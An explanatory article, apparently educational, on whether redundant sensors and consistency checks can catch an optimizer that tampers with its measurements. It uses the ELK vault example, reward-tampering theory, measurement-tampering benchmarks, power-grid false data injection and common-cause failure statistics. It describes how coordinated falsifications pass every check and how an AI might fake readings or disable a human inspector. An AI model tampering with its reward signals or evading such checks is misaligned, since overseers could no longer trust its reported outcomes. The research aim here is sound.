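# Redundant sensors and whether a capable optimizer can fake every measurement consistently

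## Why several sensors might expose tampering

Developers need a score to train an AI system, and they base it on measurements such as which tests a program passes, what a meter reads, or how a human rates a video. Each path from the state of the world to a recorded reading is a measurement channel. An optimizer is any process that searches for actions that score well, whether a trained AI agent or the training process itself. It can raise its score by doing the task or by measurement tampering, which means making the measurements show a good outcome that did not happen. A natural safeguard is redundancy, which means measuring the same thing through more channels than would be needed without tampering and treating disagreement among them as a warning.

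The usual example is a diamond in a vault. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a building full of sensors and anti-theft machinery that no human can operate well enough, so an AI operates it. A predictor takes in the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. Humans judge the predicted pictures, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. A search then runs through many action sequences and carries out the ones whose pictures should be judged best. Some of these sequences are simple enough for a human to follow, but for the many that aren't, the human has only the picture to go on.

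A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or interferes with the camera, can produce the same picture as a plan that keeps the diamond safe. In Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a robber puts a screen in front of the lens and plays a movie of the room with the diamond still in it. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photo of the diamond to the camera. The observer sees a diamond and gives a good rating, so training nudges the AI towards helping thieves do this. An AI that could easily stop the thief gets the same reward if it lets him work.

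Cameras have failed this way in practice. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability in Amazon Key* (2017) reports that security researchers froze the home camera in Amazon's courier-entry system by running a program on a computer within Wi-Fi range. A viewer still saw a closed door while someone opened it.

### From outcome to reward

The optimizer's action affects the outcome, the outcome affects the sensor reading, and the reading determines the reward. The optimizer can also change the reading or the reward directly, without going through the outcome.

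```
action ──> outcome ──> reading ──> reward
  │                       ^          ^
  └───────────────────────┴──────────┘
```

Guarding the diamond affects the camera reading, and then the score, through the diamond itself. Placing a photo on the lens changes the reading directly. Rewriting the program that computes the score bypasses the reading, so no number of extra cameras would help against it.

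*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls interference with the information that reaches the scoring program "RF-input tampering" (RF for reward function), and interference with the program itself "reward function tampering". Under its rule for reading such diagrams, an agent can have a reason to influence something, as a means to reward, only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from the agent's action to its reward. Both the diamond's safety and the camera's picture lie on such a path. This doesn't prove that the agent has a reason to influence either one, because an arrow means only that influence is possible, and how much reward it brings depends on the particular vault.

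The developers cannot tie the reward directly to the diamond because they can observe it only through an instrument such as the camera. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls such a variable latent, meaning hidden from the party in question. In the paper's example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine influences all three measurements, but the developers have no direct reading of it, so their feedback cannot depend on it directly. The paper's diagram shows this with arrows from sunshine to each measurement and none from sunshine to the score. The diamond's location plays the same role in the vault example. Redundancy is meant to exploit the fact that one hidden cause affects several measurements.

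Some assumption about the tampering is unavoidable. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved this for an agent that sees only an observed reward, which may differ from the true one. Both rewards range from 0 to 1. If every pattern of corruption is possible, then for every world there is another in which a state with true reward r instead has true reward 1 − r, but the agent observes the same rewards. Any policy's true rewards in the two worlds add up to the same constant, so a policy that does better in one does worse in the other. It follows that every policy's worst-case shortfall from the best achievable reward is at least half that of the worst policy.

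Their positive results all assume that the designers have made some states safe and that at most *q* of the others are corrupt. This limits the number of corrupt states of the world, whereas a sensor designer would limit the number of corrupt channels. But the case for redundancy depends on the same kind of assumption, that the optimizer controls only some of the cameras.

### The hope and its three assumptions

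Agreement between instruments looks like evidence that they are measuring something real. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* points out that when cameras at different angles show matching views of a diamond, the match suggests that an object in the room is causing all of them. A photo taped to one lens would spoil the match. Christiano and colleagues mention cameras that watch one another, which makes it hard to tamper with all of them at once. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* says that one hope behind various proposals for extra sensors is that another sensor or experiment might reveal that something fishy had happened.

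The hope is that if the channels are independent and the optimizer controls only some of them, a false reading will conflict with a true one. A consistency check, which tests whether several readings could all be true of the same state of the world, will then fail, and someone can inspect the vault.

A simple calculation shows how much redundancy could help. Suppose *k* channels each report whether the diamond is present, and the optimizer controls *c* of them and sets those to "present". When the diamond is gone, each untouched channel wrongly reports "present" with probability *p*. If these errors are independent, the probability that all *k* channels report "present" is *p* raised to the power *k* − *c*. With five channels, two of them under the optimizer's control, and an error rate of 5%, that probability is 0.05 cubed, or one in 8,000. If the optimizer controls all five, the exponent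 is zero and the probability is one.

The conditional and the arithmetic lean on three assumptions.

- Errors are independent. This is what permits the multiplication. If one bank of fog can blind all the cameras, the chance that three err together is at least the chance of a fog that thick, however small the cube of 5% may be.
- Access is separate. Tampering with one channel must leave the others alone, or *c* will not stay small. Five cameras on five walls look like five jobs for a burglar, until it turns out that they all write to one recorder.
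- The optimizer is not selected for agreement. The calculation treats errors in the untouched channels as bad luck on a single occasion. Suppose instead that a search tries 100,000 tampering plans, each with its own one-in-8,000 chance, and keeps whichever plans make all five channels report "present". It can expect to find about a dozen.

The last of these is easy to miss because it concerns how the optimizer came to act as it does, not the hardware. Engineers could not determine whether it held even by inspecting every cable in the vault.

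Christiano and colleagues at ARC think it is good to set up many independent sensors, but they do not want to rely on them. This approach may fail when a sophisticated system carries out a complex plan, and they dislike the prospect of adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. Sending a person to look does not solve the problem, because they count a human who visits the vault and writes a report as another sensor. In their worst case, the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

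When every measurement looks good, the case is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if tampering produced the readings. These terms come from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), which rebuilds the vault as short Python programs. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond object in it. Two characters, a protector and a robber, then run code that may change the list. Three measurements then record the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

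In one fake positive from Roger and colleagues, the robber takes the diamond and leaves behind a rock of equal hardness, which satisfies the hardness measurement. The protector has already overwritten the vault's other two measuring functions so that they return the right shine and description whatever is inside. Each measurement had to be faked separately, but all three agreed. Roger and colleagues included such cases in the harder part of their training data, where 40% of the programs were real positives and 10% were fake ones. An overseer who trusted the measurements whenever they were all positive in that part would have been wrong one time in five. The proportions were a design choice, not an estimate of how often AI systems tamper.

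### Tolerating, detecting and deterring

People who praise redundancy may mean any of three benefits. A system tolerates a fault if it still gives the right answer when a channel is broken. It detects a fault if it raises an alarm. It deters an optimizer if tampering becomes a worse way to earn reward than honest work.

In the weather example, an agent tolerates a faulty sensor. Friedl and colleagues suppose that a station's anemometer, which measures wind speed, jams and shows "no wind" from then on. A capable agent that learns of the jam, and whose answers are scored against another station's observations, stops repeating the broken instrument's reading. It instead estimates the wind from how windy the place usually is or from the remaining measurements.

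Majority voting is a cruder way to get the same benefit. If three sensors each fail 1% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only when at least two fail together, about three times in 10,000. This works well against accidental faults, such as jammed anemometers. It gives no protection against an optimizer that can reach two of the sensors, because the optimizer will corrupt both whenever doing so serves its objective, however rarely they fail by accident.

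Fault tolerance also does not guarantee detection. A system that outvotes a disagreeing sensor without reporting the disagreement copes with the fault but discards the warning. If the outvoted sensor was the only camera that had not been tampered with, the system also discards the correct reading.

Detection deters tampering only if it lowers the reward. Roger and colleagues note that detectors of diamonds and detectors of tampering can both be used to remove incentives to tamper. Harder tasks require better detectors. Suppose that good readings earn a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and an alarm cancels the reward. On a difficult task, honest work succeeds one time in five and averages 0.2. If tampering always produces good readings and the detector catches 70% of it, tampering averages 0.3, so the optimizer still does better by cheating.

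Deducting a further 0.2 for every alarm would change that by lowering the average reward for tampering to 0.16. But the fine would also penalize honest work whenever a sensor breaks by accident, which gives a developer who wants to deter tampering a reason to care about false alarms beyond wanting a working thermometer.

### The remaining terms, in a used car

Buying a used car involves most of the same ideas. The odometer, the service book and the wear on the pedals are three measurement channels for one hidden quantity, the distance the car has travelled. A seller who will try anything that raises the price is the optimizer, and winding back the odometer is measurement tampering. A buyer uses redundancy by consulting all three channels, and performs a consistency check by asking whether any single mileage could explain them all. The residual is the difference between the actual readings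 and those the best-fitting mileage would have produced.

Suppose a seller winds back a car's odometer, forges the service book to match and fits new pedals. This is a coordinated falsification, because the seller has altered several channels together so that the false readings agree. The three signs of low mileage are a fake positive, whereas they would be a real positive if the car had rarely been driven.

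Readings can also agree and be wrong when nobody has tampered with them. If a car's tyres are too small, an odometer and a trip computer that both count wheel turns will overstate the distance by the same proportion. This is a common-mode error, which shifts all the channels consistently and so leaves no disagreement to find. A shared access point is a place, in the world or in the data path, where one change alters many readings at once. If the dashboard, the garage's scanner and the inspector's form all take their figure from one chip, the seller only has to alter that chip to falsify all three.

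The buyer may also have a check the seller does not know about, such as a phone call to the previous owner. In an AI system, this would be a held-out sensor, which the developers leave out of the reward and hope the optimizer does not know about.

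## How a consistency check works and what it cannot see

A buyer who asks whether one mileage could explain the odometer, the service book and the pedals is doing informally what engineers do with a short equation:

y = Hx + e + a

The list *y* holds the readings, one from each of the *m* channels. The list *x*, called the state, holds the *n* hidden quantities that the engineers want to know. *H* is a table of numbers with a row for each channel and a column for each quantity. Multiplying *H* by a state gives the readings that perfect instruments would show in that state. The noise *e* is ordinary measurement error, and the falsification *a* lists how much tampering has changed each reading, with a zero for each untouched channel. The engineers know *y* and *H*, and have to estimate *x* without knowing *e* or *a*. When the channels are redundant, *m* is larger than *n*.

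### Three thermometers in one room

Suppose that three thermometers in the same room read 20, 20 and 26 degrees. The state is a single number, the room's temperature, and *H* is a column of three ones. The least-squares estimate is the temperature that makes the sum of the squared differences from the readings as small as possible, which here is the average, 22. The general formula is

x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy

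and the residual is r = y − Hx̂, or (−2, −2, 4) for the thermometers. When some instruments are noisier than others, engineers give the noisier ones less weight, but this makes no difference to the argument below.

Honest instruments rarely agree perfectly, so the test needs a threshold. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) describes the usual way to set one. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the sum of the squared residuals, divided by the noise variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom. Engineers pick a threshold that honest readings would exceed with only a small probability. If each thermometer has a standard error of half a degree, the three readings score 24 / 0.25 = 96. Three honest thermometers would score above 9.2 only one time in a hundred, so a score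 of 96 sets off the alarm.

A consistency check does not reveal which thermometer is wrong. Suppose three thermometers read 20, 20 and 26 degrees, giving an average of 22. If only the 26 is false, the room is at 20 degrees. If someone has lowered the other two readings by six degrees, the room is at 26. The estimate of 22 is wrong in both cases.

Now suppose the room is at 20 degrees, all three thermometers correctly read 20, and someone adds 6 to every reading. The readings and the estimate all become 26, and the residual is still zero. The residual also stays the same if the readings are slightly noisy. Readings of 19.8, 20.1 and 20.1 would become 25.8, 26.1 and 26.1, with a residual of (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) before and after. The tamperer may not have to alter the three thermometers, since a lamp placed close to all of them could have much the same effect.

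### Falsifications that fit another state

The same thing happens in any system of this form. Pick any change *c* to the state and let the falsification be a = Hc, the change in readings that *c* would cause if it were real. Putting y + Hc into the formula for the estimate gives

(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(y + Hc) = x̂ + c

so the estimate moves by exactly *c*. The new residual is

y + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = y − Hx̂

which is the old one. Whatever threshold the honest readings passed, the false readings pass too, and *c* can be as large as the attacker likes. Liu and colleagues call this a false data injection attack.

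These are also the only falsifications that leave the residual unchanged. Let P = H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ be the matrix that turns a set of readings into the readings its best-fitting state would have produced. A falsification *a* changes the residual by a − Pa. That difference is zero only if *a* is a set of readings that some state would produce, so that a = Hc for some *c*. Any other falsification is the sum of Pa, which some state would produce, and a − Pa, which changes the residual. For example, adding 6 to the third thermometer's reading splits into (2, 2, 2), which moves the estimate from 20 to 22 without changing the residual, and (−2, −2, 4), which sets off the alarm.

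The falsified readings are H(x + c) + e, which is exactly what untampered instruments would give if the state were x + c. No test that uses only the readings can tell the two situations apart, so replacing least squares with another test would not help. Similarly, comparing the verdicts of a panel of AI judges cannot reveal a bias they all share. Outside knowledge about the state can help, as when someone knows that an unheated room in January is not at 26 degrees, but the detection then depends on that knowledge rather than on the consistency of the readings.

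The false readings can shift by different amounts and still pass the check. Suppose two water tanks each have a level gauge, and a third gauge reads the difference between the levels. The three channels read *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂. With true levels of 10 and 4, the correct readings are 10, 4 and 6. An attacker who wants the first level to look 3 higher and the second 1 higher chooses c = (3, 1), which gives a = (3, 1, 2). The gauges now read 13, 5 and 8. Since 13 − 5 = 8, the residual is zero, and the error counts as common-mode here even though the channels shifted by different amounts.

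If the attacker had altered only the first gauge, the readings would have been 13, 4 and 6. The best-fitting levels would then be 12 and 5, and the residual would be (1, −1, −1). All three entries have the same size, so the residual does not show which gauge is false. No other calculation can identify it either, because the levels could be 10 and 4 with the first gauge false, 13 and 7 with the second false, or 13 and 4 with the third false.

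### How many false channels a check can handle

Whether a check works depends on how many channels the attacker has to alter to make a lie fit. For a given *c*, that is the number of nonzero entries in Hc. The rule, leaving noise aside, has two parts:

- The check detects any falsification of up to *q* channels if every nonzero Hc has at least q + 1 nonzero entries.
- The engineers can also correct it, meaning that they can recover the true state, if every nonzero Hc has at least 2q + 1 nonzero entries.

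The first part follows from the previous result. An undetectable falsification must equal Hc for some c, and an attacker who controls *q* channels can produce a falsification with at most *q* nonzero entries.

For the second part, suppose two different states could each explain the readings with at most *q* false channels. Each explanation implies a list of falsifications, and the difference between the two lists must equal Hc, where *c* is the difference between the states. Two lists with at most *q* nonzero entries each can differ in at most 2q places. So if Hc has at least 2q + 1 nonzero entries for every nonzero *c*, there is only one such explanation. If some Hc has only 2q, the attacker can falsify half of those channels so that half support one state and half support the other.

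For the three thermometers, Hc is (c, c, c), which has three nonzero entries whenever c is nonzero. The check can therefore detect two false thermometers, but the engineers can correct only one, so a majority vote fails against an attacker who controls two of the three.

The check is weaker for the tanks. Choosing c = (1, 1) gives (1, 1, 0), which has only two nonzero entries because raising both levels equally does not change their difference. The check can therefore detect one false gauge but cannot correct it. There are three gauges, just as there were three thermometers, but the gauges have to determine two unknowns instead of one.

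Correction always requires that fewer than half of the channels are false, because Hc cannot have more nonzero entries than there are channels, so 2q + 1 can be at most *m*. If two of four thermometers are false, the readings may be 20, 20, 26 and 26, with no majority for either value. Detection has no such limit, and even if nine of ten thermometers are false, their readings still differ from the tenth's if the attacker cannot reach it.

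Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker who holds any *m* − *n* + 1 channels can always find an undetectable falsification. The attacker needs a nonzero *c* for which Hc is zero on the other *n* − 1 channels. This puts *n* − 1 conditions on the *n* numbers in *c*, so a nonzero solution always exists. Each channel beyond the minimum of *n* therefore adds at most one to the number of false channels that a check is sure to detect, and it may add none.

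Because the test must tolerate some noise, an attacker's falsifications do not have to fit perfectly. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in the longer journal version under the same title, extend the attack to falsifications that stay within the tolerated error. With the thermometers above and the one-in-a-hundred threshold, an attacker who controls a single thermometer can add about 1.9 degrees to its reading without an alarm if the other readings agree perfectly. This moves the estimate by about 0.6 degrees. The shift is small, but the counting rule alone would suggest that falsifying one thermometer gains the attacker nothing.

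### Four meters out of 1,122

Researchers first studied this problem closely in power grids. A control centre cannot directly measure everything it needs to know about a grid, so it estimates the grid's state from meter readings. In the simplified linear model that Liu and colleagues used in 2009, the state is the set of voltage angles at the grid's buses, which are the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The meters record the power entering the grid at each bus and the power flowing along each line. Engineers had developed several methods for finding bad measurements, including some that could find groups of related errors, but all of them assumed that bad measurements make the residual large.

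Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard test grids. An attacker who could choose any meters and had no preference about which error to cause needed only four meters in every grid. The table compares this with the number that would be enough regardless of which meters were chosen, which follows from the *m* − *n* + 1 rule.

| Test grid | State variables (*n*) | Meters (*m*) | Enough whichever meters they are | Enough if well chosen |
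|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus | 8 | 27 | 20 | 4 |
| 14-bus | 13 | 54 | 42 | 4 |
| 30-bus | 29 | 112 | 84 | 4 |
| 118-bus | 117 | 490 | 374 | 4 |
| 300-bus | 299 | 1,122 | 824 | 4 |

The last column does not grow, because *H* consists mostly of zeros. A bus connected to the rest of the grid by a single line affects only four readings: the power entering at that bus, the power entering at its neighbour, and the flow at each end of the line. An attacker who alters those four can invent a transfer of power between the two buses, and even a thousand meters elsewhere would not expose it. By the counting rule, the check on the largest grid can therefore be guaranteed to detect at most three false meters and to correct at most one. The grid has 1,122 meters for 299 unknowns, but the guarantee depends on the redundancy at its weakest spot, not on the average.

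More ambitious attacks required more meters. Changing one chosen variable without affecting any other estimate took at most 10 meters for most variables, and fewer than 40 for any variable in the 300-bus grid. Changing ten variables at once took between 50 and 140 meters in that grid. When attackers could not choose their meters and controlled a random 30% of them, an undetectable attack existed about 60% of the time in the 300-bus grid and about 10% in the 118-bus grid.

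An attacker faces two practical obstacles. They must know *H*, which depends on how the grid is currently connected and changes with maintenance and breakdowns. They must also alter meters, many of which are in guarded substations, or change the meters' data before it is used in the estimate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both obstacles, and add in 2011 that experienced operators might notice something odd and that the linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids. The underlying problem remains in a nonlinear grid, because false readings can still be consistent with another possible state, but the attacker must know roughly the current state to compute them. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) cites an experiment on a state-of-the-art estimator in which an attack of this kind shifted an estimate by more than 50% of its nominal value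 without triggering an alarm.

### Systems that change over time

The thermometer and gauge examples each use a single set of readings. Most real systems change according to known rules, and a sequence of readings can contain more information than a single set. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) worked out how the counting rule changes for a sequence. In their model, the state at each step is *A* times the previous state, and the readings are *C* times the state plus the falsification, so *C* takes the place of *H*. The attacker can give the falsified readings any values, and the only restriction is that the attacker controls the same set of at most *q* sensors throughout.

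They show that the engineers can recover the starting state after *T* steps if and only if any two different starting states would produce different readings on more than 2*q* sensors over those steps. When *T* = 1, this is the rule for snapshots, and they point out that it is also the condition for a code to correct *q* errors in a transmitted message.

A train has three position sensors, and engineers want to use them to recover its state, which is its position and speed. A single snapshot is not enough, even if every sensor is accurate, because two trains at the same place with different speeds give identical readings. One step later, the faster train is further along. Over the two steps, any difference in position or speed appears on all three sensors, so the engineers can correct the readings of one false sensor.

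Fawzi and colleagues prove that the number of false sensors that engineers can correct stops growing after *n* time steps, where *n* is the number of state variables, and always stays below half of the sensors. They also prove that for almost all choices of *A* and *C* this number reaches the largest whole number below half, so engineers with five sensors can correct two false ones.

"Almost all" means that a system with randomly chosen numbers would have this property. Engineered systems aren't random, and may lack it because unconnected parts put exact zeros in the tables. Take two separate rooms, each with three thermometers. If the property held, the six sensors would tolerate two false ones. But a change in the first room's temperature shows up on only three sensors, however long anyone waits, so the system tolerates only one. For some systems, Fawzi and colleagues propose redesigning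 the feedback that controls the machinery so that disturbances reach more sensors. In their setting, the local controller needs a link to the sensors, and the attacker must be unable to tamper with that link.

Even when the true state is recoverable, the obvious way to find it is to look for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain all the readings, which in general takes impractically long for large systems. Fawzi and colleagues instead minimize the total size of the discrepancies, which a computer can do quickly. For the thermometers reading 20, 20 and 26, this means taking the median, 20, instead of the average. Minimizing the total needs a stricter condition than the full search. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes another method, which splits the state into components and takes a vote on each one among the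 sensors that can reconstruct it. The vote is sure to succeed only under a stricter condition than the one that makes the true state recoverable.

Current work still uses the same limit. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, gives an equivalent form, in which engineers can correct *s* false sensors only if the remaining readings would still determine the state after any 2*s* sensors were removed. It also defends the assumption that the set of false sensors is fixed, arguing that taking over a sensor is slow compared with the estimation and that an attacker who has done so will probably keep control of it. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) applies the condition to learned controllers in mobile phone networks and examines whether a safety mechanism that relies on the readings still holds. It warns that the safety guarantee fails abruptly, whereas an estimate of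 the state would get worse gradually.

### Protecting some of the channels

The most direct defence is to protect some meters completely, so that the attacker cannot change their readings. An undetectable falsification must still equal Hc, but it must now also be zero on every protected meter. If the protected meters are enough to determine the state by themselves, only *c* = 0 satisfies both conditions, so this attack is impossible. If they are not enough, some nonzero *c* leaves all their readings unchanged, and the attacker can use it. Bi and Zhang prove that protection works if and only if the state is observable from the protected meters.

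One protected thermometer out of three is enough, and so are any two of the three tank gauges. In general the operator needs at least *n* protected meters, which is 299 of the 1,122 in the 300-bus grid. Bi and Zhang call this costly, and study how to protect only the most important state variables with as few meters as possible. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard, but their approximate method took seconds on a 300-bus grid, where an exact method might take days.

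The security of this defence comes from the protected meters rather than from redundancy. Once an operator has *n* meters that nobody can falsify, those meters are enough to determine the state, and the others only reduce noise and cover for breakdowns. The defence works only if the attacker cannot access the protected meters or anything between them and the estimate. Guards and video monitoring protect the meter itself. A tamper-proof cable protects the readings in transit, but not the computer that receives them.

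A cheaper variant protects the data instead of the instruments. *Secure Distributed Consensus Estimation under False Data Injection Attacks* (Huang, Polycarpou and colleagues, 2025) considers a network in which each sensor estimates the state and sends its estimate to its neighbours. The attacker knows every parameter of the system and can eavesdrop on every link, but alters the data on only some of them. Huang and colleagues first have the sensors measure how far apart their estimates are, and prove that this closes most of the loopholes. To close the rest, they encode the data with a constantly changing table of numbers, and give a procedure for choosing which links need the encoding.

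The encoding only helps while the attacker cannot work out the code, and it only protects against falsification in transit. If a thief tapes a photo of the diamond to the camera, the system will encode and transmit the false image as usual.

Other designs accept that some falsification will go undetected. In *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues (2025) rewrite a controller so that it behaves as before when there are no disturbances or attacks, but gives an undetected attacker less influence over the machinery. They choose the version that minimizes the range of states such an attacker could push the system into, and test it on a simulation of four water tanks. They assume that the attacker may know everything about the plant, the controller and the detector, but cannot alter the commands sent to the machinery.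 The method also requires the untouched sensors to be good enough, on their own, to keep the estimation error bounded. It can allow for an attacker who controls every sensor only if the system would be stable anyway.

*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) describes a system that tries to identify false sensors and switch them off. The system estimates the probability that each sensor is under attack, updates the estimate from the alarms, and makes small test movements when the estimate is uncertain. On a simulated pendulum balanced on a cart, it did better than methods that only give less weight to suspicious readings, especially in long attacks. The attacker in the paper can alter several sensors at once, but not the motor commands or the checking program. An AI system that operates the machinery would already control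 those commands.

### Adding physical laws

A second family of defences uses facts about the world that no attacker can change. For example, everyone who walks into a street junction has to walk out of it or go into a building. Suppose that 100 people an hour enter a junction by one street, and 60 and 40 leave by two others. An attacker who adds 30 to the first count alone leaves 30 people unaccounted for. This rule works like an extra channel that always reads zero and that no attacker can alter. In the model, *c* now has to obey the rule as well as fit the readings. An attacker who controls all three counters can still pass the check by adding 30 to the first count and 15 to each of the others.

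Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, measured how much this helps. They used six years of hourly data from 58 pedestrian counters in Melbourne, which cover 1.18% of the network's 9,842 directed street segments. The counting rule does not help here because many patterns of foot traffic pass no counter, so the counts would not determine the flows even if every counter were accurate. A trained model estimates the missing flows, and the detector checks whether the counts match the model's predictions and whether the estimated flows conserve the number of people at junctions.

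The researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and the alarm threshold, and searched for the undetected falsification that would distort the estimated flows most. With one false counter, the attacker could misattribute 9.4% of the city's pedestrian-hours without the conservation check and 4.3% with it, a reduction of 54%. With 20 false counters, about a third of the total, the attacker could misattribute 62.8% without the check, and the check reduced this by only 19%. An attacker with that many counters can invent a traffic pattern that nearly conserves people. The reductions come from one search method, and Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues say that a stronger attack would lower them.

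The check also sped up detection. Against coordinated attacks on five counters, the median delay was 31 hours, compared with 95 hours for the same system without the conservation law and 93 for the best rival detector. Several of the rivals had learned how the counters usually vary together, a pattern an attacker can imitate. When the researchers replaced the street map with one that simply linked nearby segments, the reduction in worst-case damage fell to 9%, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the conservation law itself.

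*Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection* (Elnour, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained to make predictions that respect the equations of alternating-current power flow, with sensor locations chosen by a search procedure. On seven test grids with 14 to 200 buses, the detector reached an average F1 score of 93%, a measure that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. The paper gives the average false-alarm rate as 0.3% in one place and 2% in another. Choosing the sensor locations this way improved the detection rate by up to about 7% in some grids, with mixed results in others.

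These results are weaker evidence than the Melbourne ones of how a detector would handle a determined attacker. Elnour and colleagues tested small random changes, larger systematic ones, and attacks that move apparent demand between buses while keeping the total fixed. They generated these attacks from formulas, whereas the Melbourne attacker searched for attacks that would get past the particular detector in use. A detector can score well against formula-generated attacks and still miss an Hc that an attacker could produce by altering four meters.

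Physical laws also have to be strict enough to rule something out. People enter and leave Melbourne's streets through shops and stations, so the model must allow some of them to appear and disappear. When Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues removed the limit on how many, the model could fit the violations by adding or removing people, and the check became useless. Real changes in the world can also cause false alarms. In the first month of the pandemic, their best version raised an alarm in 42% of hours even though the data contained no attack, because a sudden drop in every count looks just like a coordinated falsification.

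The defence works only if the attacker can access just some of the counters and cannot change the model or the street itself. Someone who paid a crowd to walk past the counters would produce accurate readings. The defence also needs a period of untampered past data to set the alarm threshold. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues call this the weakest link, since an attacker who reached the archive could corrupt the threshold before the detector ran.

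## Sensors that fail together by accident

When fog blinds every camera in a vault, safety engineers call it a common-cause failure. The same term applies when a technician misreads a manual and miscalibrates every gauge. Engineers study these failures closely because they can undo most of what redundancy seems to offer.

Suppose that each of three channels fails with probability 0.001. If the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.001 cubed, or one in a billion. The beta-factor model, which nuclear and oil engineers use to correct this figure, divides each channel's failure probability *p* into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable all the channels at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect one channel alone. The probability that all *k* channels fail is then roughly

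βp + ((1 − β)p)ᵏ

If β is 5%, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 20,000, and the second is still about one in a billion. The system is therefore about 50,000 times more likely to fail than it would be if the channels failed independently. The third channel is nearly useless, since it lowers the probability of failure only from 5.09 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.00 × 10⁻⁵. More channels cannot reduce it below that, because they do not affect the first term. To bring the first term down to one in a billion, engineers would have to reduce β to one in a million.

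### Measured values of beta

For a long time the oil industry took its values of β from expert judgement and nuclear data. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notices from six Norwegian oil and gas installations, with help from the staff who ran the equipment. They looked for dangerous failures that automatic checks had missed, and identified those that had affected several similar components at about the same time for the same reason. The table gives their results for sensors. Process transmitters measure level, pressure, temperature and flow.

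| Equipment | Units | Dangerous undetected failures | Of these, shared | Suggested β | β in the 2013 handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas detectors | 2,239 | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 5,921 | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 1,746 | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

The new values are at least twice the old ones, and Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic. With β at 15%, three transmitters that each fail with probability 0.001 would all fail together about once in 6,700 occasions. The raw shares in the table are higher, at 27% to 29%, but they count failures shared anywhere among an installation's similar equipment, whereas β describes a redundant pair. The numbers are also small and varied widely between installations. Some had no shared failures in certain equipment groups, and others had very many.

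A shared failure needs a root cause and something that spreads it, which engineers call a coupling factor. Hauge and colleagues give the example of one operator who calibrates all the level transmitters on a tank. The operator's mistake is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that the same person calibrates every transmitter. Flame detectors that all stand in the same sea spray are coupled by their location. A coupling factor causes no failures by itself, so it can sit in a design for years before anyone notices it. (An attacker could go looking for one on purpose.)

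Nuclear engineers now mostly replace β with finer models that distinguish a failure of two components out of four from a failure of all four. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use records from American nuclear plants to estimate what share of failure events disable exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. For one set of motor-driven pumps, they estimate that 1.1% of failure events disabled two pumps. If the pumps come in pairs, this corresponds to a β of about 2%, well below the Norwegian figures for sensors.

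The share depends heavily on the cause. For the same pumps, it rises to 3.5% among failures with an environmental cause, such as heat, vibration or debris. This makes sense because neighbouring machines share their surroundings but wear out separately. Ma and colleagues also find that common-cause events fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. With fewer events, the probabilities are becoming harder to estimate.

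### Two frozen sensors and a working one

These statistics don't show what happens inside a system when most of its sensors fail in the same way. XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320, crashed off the south of France on 27 November 2008. It had three sensors measuring its angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. Above a certain angle the wings stall and stop providing enough lift, so the flight computers use the sensors to keep the aircraft below that angle.

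David and Sartorius, who worked on the investigation at the BEA, the French air-accident authority, describe it in *Hands across the sea* (2011). Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the newly painted aircraft without covering the sensors, although the procedure required it. A little water got into two of the sensors and froze during the cruise. The BEA's final report, reproduced in part in *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016), puts the blockage between 15:04 and 15:06. One sensor stuck at 4.2 degrees and the other at 3.8, both plausible angles for an aircraft in level flight. The monitoring system gave the crew no warning.

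The flight was a check before the aircraft went back to its owner, Air New Zealand, and it included a test of the stall protection. The crew improvised this test at about 4,000 feet instead of the 14,000 that Airbus specifies. They slowed down and waited for the computers to intervene, but the two frozen sensors had disabled the protection and made the minimum speeds on the pilots' displays too low.

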